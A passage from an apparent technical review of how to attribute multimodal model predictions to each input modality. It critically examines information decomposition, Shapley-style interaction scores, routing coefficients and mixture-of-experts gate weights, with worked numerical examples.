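Other methods look for interactions in the model's outputs without measuring information. EMAP, which Hessel and Lee introduced in 2020, finds the closest additive model, meaning the sum of a text-only function and an image-only function that best matches the original model's outputs. For N examples, it runs the model on every text with every image. The additive output for example i is then:

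(average output for text i over all images) + (average output for image i over all texts) − (average over all pairs)

Comparing the additive version's accuracy with the original's shows how much the interactions matter. For a perfect exclusive-or model, every average is 0.5, so the additive version outputs 0.5 for every example and is no more accurate than chance.

A model can also contain an interaction that its task does not require. For example, a model for the duplicate task might output 1 only if both inputs are 1. Its additive version outputs −0.25 for a pair of 0s and 0.75 for a pair of 1s, so with a cutoff of 0.5 it is still always right. EMAP also requires many model runs. For 500 examples it needs 250,000, nearly all of them on mismatched pairs like those the perceptual score relies on.

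InterSHAP, by Wenderoth and colleagues (2025), extends Shapley values to interactions. For two modalities, the interaction is:

v(both) − v(text) − v(image) + v(neither)

In the duplicate task, each modality's own effect is 0.5 and the interaction between the two modalities is −0.5. In the exclusive-or task, each modality's own effect is 0 and the interaction is +0.5. A modality's Shapley value is its own effect plus half the interaction, so it is 0.25 in both tasks.

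If v is measured in bits and is 0 with no input, the interaction equals synergy minus redundancy (S − R). A task with equal amounts of the two would therefore have an interaction of zero, and only the full decomposition would show that both were present. InterSHAP has the advantage of working for a single prediction and for any number of modalities. Wen and colleagues report that it also found markedly more synergy than partial information decomposition did in artificial data that contained only synergy.

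MultiSHAP (Wang and Wang, 2025) calculates how each image patch interacts with each text token, and whether the two reinforce or suppress each other. A caption of 24 tokens and an image of 16 patches form 384 pairs, and Amit and colleagues note that the sampling this requires takes a lot of computation.

### Information in the data or in the model?

The four parts of a decomposition describe the dataset if Y is the true label. If Y is the model's own prediction, they describe what the model's answers depend on, whether or not those answers are right.

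Choi and colleagues' 2025 clinical study is an example of the first kind. When they used only patients with complete records, a chest X-ray appeared to supply 5% unique diagnostic information. After they corrected for which patients were missing an X-ray, the figure fell to 1.8%. The studies of vision-language models below measure the second kind in several ways.

### What large vision-language models use

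Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, decomposed the answers of 26 models on four sets of multiple-choice questions. They ran each model with the image and text together, with the image alone, and with the text alone. When they removed a modality, they replaced its embeddings with random numbers that had the same mean and spread. BATCH then estimated the four parts from the probabilities the model gave to the answer options, without using the true answers.

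Redundancy and image-unique information were consistently small. Synergy had a large share on MMBench, which tests general visual reasoning, and on POPE, which asks whether an object appears in a photo. Text-unique information had a larger share on Reefknot, which asks about relations between objects, and on PMC-VQA, which uses medical images. On MMBench and POPE, models with more synergy tended to be more accurate (rank correlations of 0.75 and 0.74, where 1 would mean identical rankings). The correlation was weaker on Reefknot (0.36) and PMC-VQA (0.43).

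Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, found the same split when they tested 20 models on six benchmarks. They used BATCH and random substitutes too, so the agreement does not rule out an error common to both studies. Their results for two models of similar accuracy show how different the profiles can be:

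| Model and benchmark | Accuracy with image | Accuracy without image | Synergy (bits) | Text-unique (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MMBench | 85.4% | 74.2% | 1.10 | 0.63 |
| Gemma3-27B, MMBench | 84.1% | 83.2% | 0.15 | 1.78 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, PMC-VQA | 53.1% | 50.8% | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Gemma3-27B, PMC-VQA | 53.4% | 53.2% | 0.02 | 2.00 |

A choice among four options holds at most 2 bits, so the 2.00 bits in the last row mean that the text alone practically determines which option Gemma3-27B picks on the medical questions. This doesn't mean the text contains the right answer, since the model was right only 53% of the time. Neither model gained much from seeing the medical images.

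Image-unique information is nearly absent because an image without its question cannot indicate whether the answer is A, B, C or D. If the image alone supplies almost nothing, then by the first equation both R and the image's unique part are almost 0. The text's unique part is then about equal to what the text supplies alone. Synergy is about equal to what the image adds to the text, so in these studies it is close to a leave-one-out score for the image, in bits.

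This has the advantage that the definition of redundancy hardly matters, but it also weakens one piece of evidence for the method. Xiu and colleagues removed the images and found that models with more synergy lost more accuracy, with correlations of 0.81 on MMBench and 0.74 on POPE. Synergy and the loss in accuracy both compare the model with and without the image, so they should agree.

A model can use an image and still show low synergy. In one example, Xiu and colleagues asked Gemma3 which US state a map showed. The model favored Vermont from the text alone and correctly chose Massachusetts when given the map, yet the estimated synergy was zero.

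### Video and sound

With three modalities, a full decomposition has 18 parts instead of four. Fang and colleagues avoid this by holding the text fixed and decomposing only what video and audio add to it:

I(Y; video, audio | text) = U_video + U_audio + R + S

One study tested three models on questions about videos of musical performances, including 1,800 questions meant to require both sight and sound. For Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, the video-unique part on these questions was 1.42, the audio-unique part 0.65, synergy 0.32, and redundancy almost zero. The four parts ranked in the same order for the other two models. Pairing questions with the wrong video also reduced accuracy more than pairing them with the wrong sound.

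Fang and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble combining sight and sound. But the low synergy may be partly due to the questions, many of which could be answerable without combining the two. Qwen2.5-Omni 7B answered 62% of them correctly with sound and 58% without it. Decomposing the model's predictions cannot distinguish these explanations unless the result is compared with a decomposition that uses the true answers.

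### Inside the network

Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, analyzed all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B. They used six types of question about photos, and only questions that the models answered correctly, so the prediction and the label were the same. At each layer, they averaged the activations separately over the image's positions and the question's positions, then decomposed the information about the answer in the two averages.

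Image-unique information was highest in the first layers and then declined. Language-unique information rose steeply from about layer 19 and made up about 82% of the total at the last layer, compared with 6% for image-unique information. Question positions can take in information from image positions at every layer, so the 82% includes information that came from the image and doesn't measure how much the question's words supplied. Wu and colleagues describe this as a translation of visual evidence into language.

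Wu and colleagues tested whether question positions get decisive information from image positions by blocking the route from image to question positions in LLaVA-1.6-7B. If they do, blocking the route should reduce language-unique information. It rose by 4% to 10% in three of the six tasks and fell by no more than about 3% in the others. They interpret the increases as compensation for the blocked route. That is possible, but if both increases and decreases fit the theory, the test supports it only weakly.

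Amit and colleagues also used internal embeddings, sorting the text, image and output embeddings of four models into clusters. They decomposed the information that the text and image clusters provided about the output cluster, and defined a modality's contribution as its share of the unique information, U₁ / (U₁ + U₂). The text's share ranged from 49% to 65% across five benchmarks.

This score leaves out redundancy and synergy. In both the duplicate and exclusive-or tasks, neither modality has unique information, so the score is 0 divided by 0. The score also depends on how the model merges the modalities. The image's share was 55% when the image guided text processing and 38% when the text guided image processing.

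Three of the studies included LLaVA-1.5-7B, and their results look incompatible:

| Study | Inputs to the decomposition | What Y is | Result for LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiu and colleagues | Image and text embeddings as they enter the network | The model's choice among the options | Synergy is the largest part |
| Wu and colleagues | Averages at image and question positions in the last layer | The answer, on questions the model got right | 82% language-unique, 6% image-unique |
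| Amit and colleagues | Clusters of internal text and image embeddings | The cluster of the output embedding | On GQA, 58% of unique information from text, 42% from the image |

Much of the conflict between the studies disappears once it is clear which inputs each one measured from. Suppose the model needs both the photo and the question to find an answer, and combines them in its middle layers. That answer counts as synergy when measured from the original inputs, but as language-unique when measured from the last layer, where the question positions already contain it. The studies also used different questions, estimators and definitions of redundancy, so nobody can say how much of the difference comes from each.

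### How large are the errors?

Some of the published numbers are impossible. The four parts add up to the total information about Y, which cannot exceed the uncertainty in Y. On POPE, every answer is yes or no, so the uncertainty is at most 1 bit. Yet Fang and colleagues' four parts add up to more than 1 bit for 16 of the 20 models, and to 1.38 bits for one of them. An error of 0.38 bits is larger than many of the parts. Errors of this size probably don't explain the large contrast between Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma3 on MMBench, but they may explain small differences between models.

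The numbers from Wu and colleagues are even less reliable. Their totals for LLaVA-1.5-7B average 22 bits, enough to single out one answer among about five million. They also set redundancy equal to the smaller of the two modalities' separate information, so one modality's unique information should be exactly zero, but both are above zero in five of the six tasks. Their abstract reports synergy below 2%, while their results for individual tasks range from 2.5% to 11%. They advise caution about absolute values and place more trust in the trends across layers.

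The substitute for a removed input is another source of error, as it is for the removal methods. A model that receives random numbers in place of a question may not respond as it would to the image alone. Both Xiu et al. and Fang et al. list this as a limitation.

All four parts are averages over a dataset, so they don't show how to divide credit for a single prediction. Fang and colleagues describe a formal theory for individual cases as an open problem. They calculate a score for each example, but it can be negative, and it depends on which other examples are in the same batch, so they average it over 50 random batches. They use the scores only to decide which training examples to emphasise. Compared with ordinary training on the same examples, this raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on one benchmark from 62.0% to 64.3% but lowered Gemma3-12B's from 56.2% to 54.3%. A doctor can calculate an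 InterSHAP interaction for one patient's prediction, but there is no agreed way to divide that prediction into redundancy, uniqueness and synergy.

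## What do routing coefficients say about each modality?

Researchers can build a model in which every modality, and every combination of modalities, has its own pathway to the prediction, rather than analysing a finished model. The model weights these pathways separately for each input, and researchers can read the weights without running it again. Tsai, Ma and colleagues (2020) used this approach in *Multimodal Routing* to predict a speaker's sentiment or emotion in video clips from words, voice and facial expression.

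### From seven features to a prediction

Multimodal Routing adapts a procedure from capsule networks, which are image-recognition networks that try to link the parts of an object to the whole. For one clip, it works as follows:

1. Encoders produce seven features, each a list of 64 numbers. Three come from a single modality (text, acoustic and visual), three from a pair, and one from all three.
2. The encoders also give each feature i an activation pᵢ, a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the feature is present.
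3. Each possible answer j has a "concept" cⱼ, also a list of 64 numbers. Sentiment runs from −3 (highly negative) to +3 (highly positive), so there are seven concepts.
4. A learned matrix Wᵢⱼ turns feature i into a "vote" for answer j, written fᵢWᵢⱼ. The starting concepts combine the votes with equal weights.
5. The model measures how well each vote agrees with its concept by taking their dot product (multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results). A softmax, which turns any set of numbers into positive ones that add up to 1, converts the agreements into routing coefficients:

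   rᵢⱼ = exp(⟨fᵢWᵢⱼ, cⱼ⟩) / Σₖ exp(⟨fᵢWᵢₖ, cₖ⟩), where k runs over all the answers

6. The model recomputes each concept with the new coefficients:

   cⱼ = Σᵢ pᵢ rᵢⱼ fᵢWᵢⱼ

7. It repeats steps 5 and 6 once.
8. A learned list of numbers oⱼ turns each concept into a score, which is a sum of seven terms, one per feature:

   scoreⱼ = Σᵢ pᵢ rᵢⱼ ⟨oⱼ, fᵢWᵢⱼ⟩

For sentiment, a final softmax converts the seven scores into probabilities.

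### One round with numbers

Suppose there are only two features, text and acoustic, and two answers, "positive" and "negative". Each vote and concept is a single number, and o is 1 for both answers. The activations are 1 for text and 0.8 for acoustic. The text votes are 2 for "positive" and −1 for "negative", and the acoustic votes are 1 and −2.

With every coefficient at 0.5, the starting concepts are:

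c(positive) = 0.5 × (1 × 2 + 0.8 × 1) = 1.4

c(negative) = 0.5 × (1 × (−1) + 0.8 × (−2)) = −1.3

The text's agreement is 2 × 1.4 = 2.8 with "positive" and (−1) × (−1.3) = 1.3 with "negative". The softmax converts these to 0.82 and 0.18. The acoustic feature's agreements are 1.4 and 2.6, which become 0.23 and 0.77.

| Feature and answer | p | r | p × r | Vote | Full term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
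| Text, positive | 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 2 | 1.64 |
| Text, negative | 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 | −1 | −0.18 |
| Acoustic, positive | 0.8 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 1 | 0.19 |
| Acoustic, negative | 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.61 | −2 | −1.23 |

The scores are 1.82 for "positive" and −1.41 for "negative", so the model gives "positive" a probability of 96%. A second round would change the coefficients somewhat (the text's would rise from 0.82 to 0.90) but wouldn't change any of the signs.

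### Why a coefficient is not a share

The coefficients of each feature add up to 1 over the answers, so a text coefficient of 0.82 for "positive" means that 82% of the text's own weight went to that answer, not that the text supplied 82% of the prediction. The coefficients don't add up to 1 over the features. For "positive", they come to 0.82 + 0.23 = 1.05. A feature whose votes were all zero would still have a coefficient of 0.5 for each answer, although it would add nothing to either score.

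Tsai and colleagues explain single predictions with p × r, which leaves out the last part of each term, ⟨oⱼ, fᵢWᵢⱼ⟩. That part can be negative. In the example, the acoustic feature lowered the score for "negative" by 1.23, but its largest p × r is 0.61, for "negative", so a reader would conclude that the voice raised that score. The feature's coefficient is high because its vote and the concept are both negative numbers, which makes their product positive. Training may make such reversals rare in a real model, but Tsai and colleagues do not report the signed products, so their results cannot show how rare.

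Attention weights, which many networks use to combine parts of an input, have the same problem. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) points out that an attention weight ignores the vector it multiplies, and proposes measuring the length of the weighted vector instead. Like the attention weight, this length has no sign. For routing, the full term is a single signed number that the model already computes, so reporting it would require no extra computation.

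Even the full term has to be compared between answers, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The acoustic feature raised the score for "positive" by 0.19 and lowered the score for "negative" by 1.23, so it widened the gap between them by 1.42. The text widened it by 1.82. By this measure the acoustic feature supplied 44% of the gap, whereas its share of p × r for "positive" is only 18%.

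### What the routing found in video clips

Tsai and colleagues tested the model on CMU-MOSEI, a set of 23,454 clips of film reviews from YouTube. The model chose the right one of seven sentiment levels 51.6% of the time, compared with 51.8% for the Multimodal Transformer, an earlier network without separate terms for each feature. Keeping the pathways separate therefore reduced accuracy only slightly by the standards of 2020. Accuracy was 50.6% with only one round of routing, and 48.6% when the model kept the activations but had no routing coefficients. In October 2026, *Text-Anchored Modality Experts with Uncertainty-Guided Routing for Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (Huang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reported 56.0% to 56.5% on the same task. Its model has a newer language encoder, so the gap doesn't measure how much separate pathways reduce accuracy today.

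For a global explanation, Tsai and colleagues averaged each coefficient over the dataset and calculated 95% confidence intervals. If the coefficients were all equal, each would be 1/7, or about 0.143.

| Feature | Sentiment | Average coefficient (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Acoustic | −3 | 0.531 to 0.747 |
| Text–acoustic | +3 | 0.728 to 0.904 |
| Text | −2 | 0.349 to 0.511 |
| Text | 0 | 0.194 to 0.328 |

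They conclude that the model relies on voice for extremely negative predictions, text and voice together for extremely positive ones, and text for neutral ones.

The averages do not support this, because they cover all clips, regardless of prediction. The midpoints for the acoustic feature at −3 (0.64) and the text–acoustic feature at +3 (0.82) sum to more than 1, so both links must often be strong in the same clip, even though no clip is both extremely negative and extremely positive. A high average shows where a feature's weight usually goes, but the acoustic feature could still lower the score for −3 in most clips. The claim about neutral predictions also compares coefficients across features, although the softmax normalises them across answers. The text has the highest coefficient of any feature for neutral, but its own strongest link is to −2.

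The intervals are also surprisingly wide for a test set of more than 4,600 clips. If values between 0 and 1 average 0.64, the interval can be that wide only if there are fewer than about 80 independent values. The interval for the average of p × r for the acoustic feature at −3 is 0.587 to 0.789, and its midpoint is higher than that for the average of r alone. Since p is never above 1, this is impossible if both averages cover the same clips. The published averages probably come from different small samples.

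### Evidence for the interpretation

Tsai and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence. For the first, they show p × r for the correct label in six clips and explain why the pattern makes sense. In one clip, a reviewer frowns as he mentions that *Sweeney Todd* is a musical and advises people who dislike musicals not to see it. The correct label is neutral, and p × r is high for the text–visual feature. They reason that a viewer needs both the frown and the words to identify the sentiment as neutral.

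They also compare the averages with findings from psychology. Research on emotional voices fits the importance of the acoustic feature for negative sentiment, and another study found that anger is more intense in voice and face together than in either alone. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, this shows that the explanations are plausible, but not that they are faithful, because how people express anger is not evidence of how this model detects it. A more direct check would have been to switch off the acoustic feature and count how many predictions of −3 changed.

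Later work has often relied on the same kind of evidence. *Learning to Route* (2025) tested a model that chooses a pathway for each case on artificial data where the relevance of each modality was known, and reports that the model recovered interpretable routing. But for real psychotherapy records, its evidence is that the routing matches intuition.

Studies of capsule networks give some reason to doubt that a large routing coefficient means a large effect on the output. *Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm* (Paik, Kwak and Kim, 2019) compared five routing procedures with simply using equal or random coefficients. On a standard set of small photographs, the original capsule network was right 88.4% of the time with three rounds of routing, 90.9% with equal coefficients and 91.1% with random ones. More rounds of routing pushed the coefficients towards extremes but rarely changed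 the answer. In another test, Paik and colleagues trained the network with routing and then replaced its coefficients with equal ones, and accuracy stayed at about 91%.

Multimodal Routing may be different, since it scored three percentage points higher than the version without coefficients. But that version was trained separately, and nobody replaced the coefficients in the finished Multimodal Routing model, as Paik and colleagues did with other models.

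Coefficients may also vary less between inputs than the word "routing" suggests. In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) examined capsule networks with several layers of routing. In the middle layers, each capsule had fewer than two effective destinations out of up to 16, whatever the image. The last layer varied more, which they attribute to the direct effect of the training labels on it. Multimodal Routing's only routing layer comes right before the answers, so it most resembles that last layer. Even so, an average of 0.82 for one link leaves limited room for differences between clips.

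### Ten routes for a hospital patient

Hooman and colleagues adapted the idea to their intensive-care model, which has ten routes: one each for measurements, notes and chest X-rays, six for ordered pairs, and one for all three.

The pairs are ordered because the model treats "notes updated from the X-ray" and "X-ray updated from the notes" as different routes, both built with cross-attention. For the first, the model compares each piece of the notes with every region of the X-ray and averages the regions, giving more weight to those that match best. It adds this average to the original piece of text, passes the result through a small network, and averages over all the pieces. For the reverse route, it starts from the regions of the X-ray and adds text. Both routes can carry content from both modalities. The three-modality route combines all six pair routes.

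Each route r has an activation α for the patient p, and a routing coefficient R for the patient and the possible diagnosis c. The model adds up the routes' content vectors e:

d(p, c) = Σᵣ R(p, r, c) × α(p, r) × e(p, r), with Σᵣ R(p, r, c) = 1

A final layer turns d into a prediction. Here the coefficients sum to 1 over the routes, so R is a route's share of the weight, unlike r in Multimodal Routing. Hooman and colleagues report α × R as each route's "effective contribution". This product still leaves out the content vector, so it doesn't show whether a route raised or lowered the predicted risk, or by how much.

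Hooman and colleagues used a larger set of 11,230 stays for the 25 diagnoses, and held back a fifth of the stays for testing in both tasks. The table compares their model with versions that lack one component and with MoE-Health, the best of four comparison models. MoE-Health is a mixture of experts, a related design that uses gate weights to combine sub-networks.

| Model | Death: AUROC | Death: F1 | Diagnoses: AUROC | Diagnoses: F1 |
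|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full routing model | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| No cross-attention | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| No activations | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| No routing coefficients | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| MoE-Health | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.47 |

Every component improves the predictions, but that doesn't make the weights good explanations. The weights can be necessary for accurate predictions even if a large weight doesn't mean a large effect on the prediction.

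### Routes that mix modalities

The three-modality route has the largest average weight for both death and the diagnoses. For cardiovascular, kidney and infectious diagnoses, it has 15% to 17% of the weight and the notes-only route has 12% to 14%, compared with 10% each if all routes were weighted equally.

Seven of the ten routes are mixed, and there is no rule for dividing a mixed route's weight among its inputs. Six routes include the notes: their own, four of the pairs, and the three-modality route. If all ten weights were equal, the notes' share could be anything from 10%, counting only their own route, to 60%, counting every route that includes them.

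A mixed route can get a high score even when one of its modalities is useless. In *Interpretable Tensor Fusion*, Varshneya, Ledent and colleagues (2024) created data with three modalities, each a sequence of letters. The label was an exclusive-or: it depended on whether exactly one of the first two sequences contained a certain pattern, and the third sequence was irrelevant. They trained Multimodal Routing on the data, averaged its coefficients and rescaled them to add up to 1. The largest score should have gone to the pair of useful modalities, but it went to the combination of all three.

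Varshneya and colleagues explain this for networks that combine modalities by multiplying their features. Suppose one modality's feature is the list (1, u₂, u₃) and another's is (1, v₂, v₃). Multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other gives nine products, including u₂ × 1 and 1 × v₂. The combined feature therefore contains both original lists, and training can favor it even when the modalities don't interact. Their method subtracts averages, which turns a constant such as the 1 into 0, and it gave the highest score to the correct pair.

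The test is not entirely fair to Multimodal Routing, because the rescaling treats coefficients as shares, which they were never meant to be. The model may also have used its three-modality feature to solve the task. In that case the score would correctly describe the pathway, and the only mistake would be to take it as evidence that the third modality mattered.

*I2-KAN* (Xie, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a sentiment model as a successor to Multimodal Routing and similar methods. The model has six separate pathways, one for each modality and one for each pair, but none for all three modalities together. Xie and colleagues find that a modality that predicts poorly alone, such as the voice, can still be useful in a pair, which the exclusive-or task shows is possible. But each pair pathway starts from the two modalities' features placed side by side, so the text–acoustic pathway contains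 all of the text. If the prediction is sensitive to that pathway, the text alone could be the reason. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that placing features side by side is not an interaction, and they rely on later layers to learn one.

### What happens when a route is switched off

Hooman and colleagues test their weights by masking modalities at test time. They disable every route that involves the masked modality and rescale the remaining coefficients to add up to 1. They conclude that the weights match what the model relies on.

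Their results for acute cerebrovascular disease (stroke and related conditions) contradict this. The route "X-ray updated from the notes" has 40% of the weight, far more than an equal share. Removing the X-rays disables that route but lowers F1 only from 0.61 to 0.60, while removing the notes lowers it to 0.12. Splitting the route's weight equally between the two inputs would have credited the X-ray with 20% of the prediction. The route's content probably came almost entirely from the notes, and when the X-ray is missing, most of the weight moves to the notes' own route.

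The type of notes used may help explain the fall to 0.12. *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) describes the database they came from, which contains two kinds of document, discharge summaries and radiology reports. Hooman and colleagues excluded the discharge summaries because they state the diagnoses. That leaves the radiology reports, which cover CT and MRI scans as well as X-rays. A report on a brain scan can describe a stroke directly, so the suspected shortcut may be the model using a radiologist's finding. To predict diagnoses, the model used documents from the whole stay, so that finding could have been the basis of the diagnosis it was meant to predict.

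When the chest X-ray is removed, the notes may also still contain the radiologist's description of it. For respiratory diagnoses, the average F1 falls from 0.40 to 0.31 without X-rays and to 0.33 without notes, but the model can probably still get some of the X-ray's information from the notes when only the X-ray is removed. Conduction disorders of the heart show a pattern similar to that of stroke, with an F1 of 0.57 with all inputs, 0.51 without X-rays and 0.29 without notes, possibly because chest X-ray reports often mention pacemakers, which treat some of these disorders.

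Other weights also fail to match the masking results. Measurements alone have 32% of the weight for complications of medical care and 22% for metabolic diagnoses. If the weights matched the model's reliance on each modality, removing one of the others should harm predictions of complications less than predictions of metabolic diagnoses, but it harms them more. F1 for complications falls by 0.04 without X-rays and 0.03 without notes, while F1 for metabolic diagnoses falls by 0.01 in each case. Hooman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model integrates its evidence badly for complications, but it could equally mean that the weights are a poor guide to what the model uses.

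Masking also has a flaw, because it removes more than one modality's information. Without X-rays, the model loses six of its ten routes, including the three-modality route, which also carries measurements and notes. The drop in AUROC from 0.80 to 0.74 for predicting death therefore reflects both the loss of the images and the loss of routes the model had learned to use for the other modalities.

The rescaling also makes changes in the weights hard to interpret. Suppose the measurements' own route has 22% of the weight, and masking disables routes that together have half. Rescaling raises that route's weight to 44%, even if the model responds to the measurements as before. Hooman and colleagues describe such shifts as the model compensating for the missing input, but a shift is evidence of compensation only if it is larger than rescaling alone would produce.

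### Do notes make the predictions of death worse?

Measurements alone predict death with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.74 for measurements and notes together. Hooman and colleagues nevertheless describe the pair as showing "strong synergy". The pair does score higher on the 25 diagnoses, with 0.71 compared with 0.67 for measurements alone and 0.69 for notes alone.

The 0.76 and the 0.74 may come from different models. The caption of the results table describes one model, trained on all three modalities, with inputs masked at test time. But according to the method description, masking was used for pairs, while each single modality was "assessed independently", and the measurements were always kept because hiding them would be unrealistic. Yet the table has rows for notes alone and X-rays alone, which masking could produce only by hiding the measurements. The single-modality rows therefore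 seem to come from models trained on one modality each.

If so, the comparison is weak evidence about the notes. A model trained only on measurements learned to predict from them alone, whereas the masked model had lost six routes that it was trained to use. The fall from 0.76 to 0.70 when X-rays are added to the measurements would likewise be a difference between two models rather than the effect of adding X-rays to one.

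If all the rows come from the same masked model, adding the notes did make its predictions slightly worse. Chance could also explain the gap between 0.76 and 0.74, since both figures have a reported spread of ±0.02. It is less likely to explain the 0.70, which has a spread of ±0.01.

Running the full model with only the measurements' route switched on would settle the question. It would also help to add the only combination missing from the table, notes and X-rays without measurements. Readers need that row to calculate Shapley values for the three modalities and compare them with the routing weights.

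## Do expert and gate weights show which modality mattered?

A gate is a small network, or sometimes just a set of learned numbers, that weights the results a model combines. In a mixture of experts, those results come from sub-networks called experts. The weights usually come from a softmax, so they sum to 1, but a result with a weight of 0.8 doesn't necessarily account for 80% of the prediction.

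Suppose an image expert and a text expert each give a patient one score for "high risk" and one for "low risk", and the gate strongly favours the image:

| Expert | Weight | Score for high risk | Score for low risk | Difference | Weight × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Text | 0.2 | 3.0 | −1.0 | 4.0 | 0.80 |

The combined scores are 1.48 and 0.60, a gap of 0.88, so the model gives "high risk" a probability of 71%. The image expert has 80% of the weight but supplies only 9% of the gap, because its two scores are almost equal. If they were exactly equal, the probability would be 69%. If the text expert's two scores were equal instead, the probability would be 52%.

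The gate usually receives all the inputs too. If a different note changed the weights to 0.5 and 0.5, the image expert's term would fall from 0.08 to 0.05, even though the X-ray was the same. Part of the note's effect on the prediction therefore comes through the image expert's weight.

### I2MoE: one expert for each kind of interaction

Some designs assign experts to types of interaction between modalities instead of to individual modalities. According to Wen and colleagues, an early one was based on the observation that a single fusion model detected sarcasm with an F1 of about 89% when the modalities were redundant, but only 24% when the sarcasm depended on synergy.

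Xin, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *I2MoE*, train such experts together with the rest of the model. For n modalities there are n + 2 experts: one for each modality's unique information, one for synergy and one for redundancy. Every expert receives the embeddings of all the modalities. A separate network computes the weights from the same embeddings, and the prediction is a weighted sum of the experts' predictions:

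ŷ = Σᵢ wᵢŷᵢ

Training works as follows:

1. Run every expert on the complete input.
2. Replace one modality's embedding with a random vector and run every expert again. Repeat this for each modality.
3. Calculate an interaction loss for each expert from how its output changed.
4. Average these losses over the experts, multiply by a constant λ, and add the result to the ordinary prediction loss.

For classification, the interaction losses take three forms:

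- The text-uniqueness expert's output should stay similar when another modality is random and change when the text is random. The loss is max(0, d(complete, other replaced) − d(complete, text replaced) + margin), where d is the distance between two outputs.
- The synergy expert's output should change whichever modality is random. Its loss is the average cosine similarity between the complete output and each altered one. Cosine similarity compares the direction of two lists of numbers and ignores their size.
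- The redundancy expert's output should stay the same whichever modality is random. Its loss is 1 minus that average similarity.

Xin and colleagues tested the method on five datasets. The table compares the Multimodal Transformer with a version of I2MoE that uses that transformer for each expert. The figures are accuracy, except for film genres, where they are F1 scores.

| Dataset | Prediction | Modalities | Examples | Original | I2MoE |
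|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI | Alzheimer's diagnosis | Brain scan, genetic, clinical, biospecimen | 2,380 | 59.6% | 65.1% |
| MIMIC-IV | Death within a year | Laboratory values, notes, diagnosis codes | 9,003 | 72.4% | 69.8% |
| IMDB | Film genres | Poster, plot | 25,959 | 59.7% | 61.0% |
| MOSI | Sentiment | Video, audio, text | 2,199 | 68.8% | 71.9% |
| ENRICO | Type of app screen | Screenshot, wireframe | 1,460 | 47.4% | 48.2% |

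On MIMIC-IV, accuracy fell and AUROC stayed at 0.69. When the experts used another type of network, accuracy on this dataset fell by 11.8 points and AUROC rose by less than one point. Xin and colleagues attribute such drops in accuracy to the unequal numbers of patients who lived and died.

I2MoE also has four to six times as many parameters as the original network. But size alone doesn't explain the gain on ADNI, because accuracy fell to 58.7% when Xin and colleagues removed the interaction loss and kept the experts. On ENRICO, the same change lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points, less than the spread between runs.

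### Did the experts become what their names say?

Every expert receives every modality, so a "text-uniqueness expert" can still use the other modalities, and its name describes only what training encouraged. The losses also permit experts that don't fit their names. An expert that adds a text score to an image score will change its output when either input is random, so it can do well on the synergy loss without any interaction between the two. An expert that gives every case the same answer has a perfect redundancy loss. The prediction loss doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to the weighted sum of the experts' outputs.

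In an appendix, Xin and colleagues connect their losses to partial information decomposition, but the losses there compare each expert's output with the true label, whereas the training losses compare an expert's outputs with each other. For the models in the table, λ, which controls how strongly the experts are pushed to specialise, was 0.5 on three datasets, 0.01 on MIMIC-IV and 0.005 on MOSI.

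The experts often disagree, which is part of the evidence for specialisation. At least one expert differed from the others in 60% of cases on MOSI, 81% on ADNI, 85% on MIMIC-IV and nearly all on the other two datasets. But ENRICO has 20 types of screen, and each expert was right less than half the time, so unanimous answers would be rare there with or without specialisation. Disagreement also doesn't show that the experts differ in the way their names suggest.

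On MIMIC-IV, the model was right in only 42% of cases when all the experts agreed, compared with 75% when they disagreed. One possible cause is an expert that gives almost everyone the less common answer, since any agreement would then almost always be on that answer. Such an expert would also satisfy the redundancy loss.

Xin and colleagues also asked 15 people to judge the expert weights for 20 films each. The weights made sense "mostly" or "completely" in 70% of the 300 ratings. Similarly, Wen and colleagues report that neuropathologists found the weights clinically plausible in PathMoE, a successor that classifies children's brain tumours. These judgements of plausibility cannot establish faithfulness.

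A direct test would replace one modality in held-out cases and check whether each expert's output changes as expected from its name. *Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) adds a penalty that makes the experts' internal representations less alike. This should make the experts more different, but it doesn't determine what the differences mean.

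For single cases, Xin and colleagues show each expert's score, its weight and the product of the two. The product is the full term from the two-expert example, and it shows whether an expert raised or lowered a genre's score. Their summaries of whole datasets use only the weights.

*Understanding Structured Health Data through Interaction-Aware Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) shows that the weights alone can be misleading. It applied I2MoE to hospital records, treating different parts of the record as modalities. The synergy and redundancy experts had much of the weight, yet removing either or both caused no statistically significant loss in performance. Their large weights therefore did not mean that the model needed them. They were not necessarily unused, since the remaining experts may have been able to supply the same information. The paper treats the weights as a description of how the model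 allocates its predictions, not as clinical evidence of synergy.

Weights and importance can also agree. *Adaptive Hierarchical Representation Alliance for Multimodal Learning* (2026) plotted expert weights beside separate estimates of each expert's contribution, and experts with higher weights tended to have higher estimated contributions. This gives readers more reason to trust that model's weights, but most papers leave out such a comparison.

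### Using SHAP values as the weights

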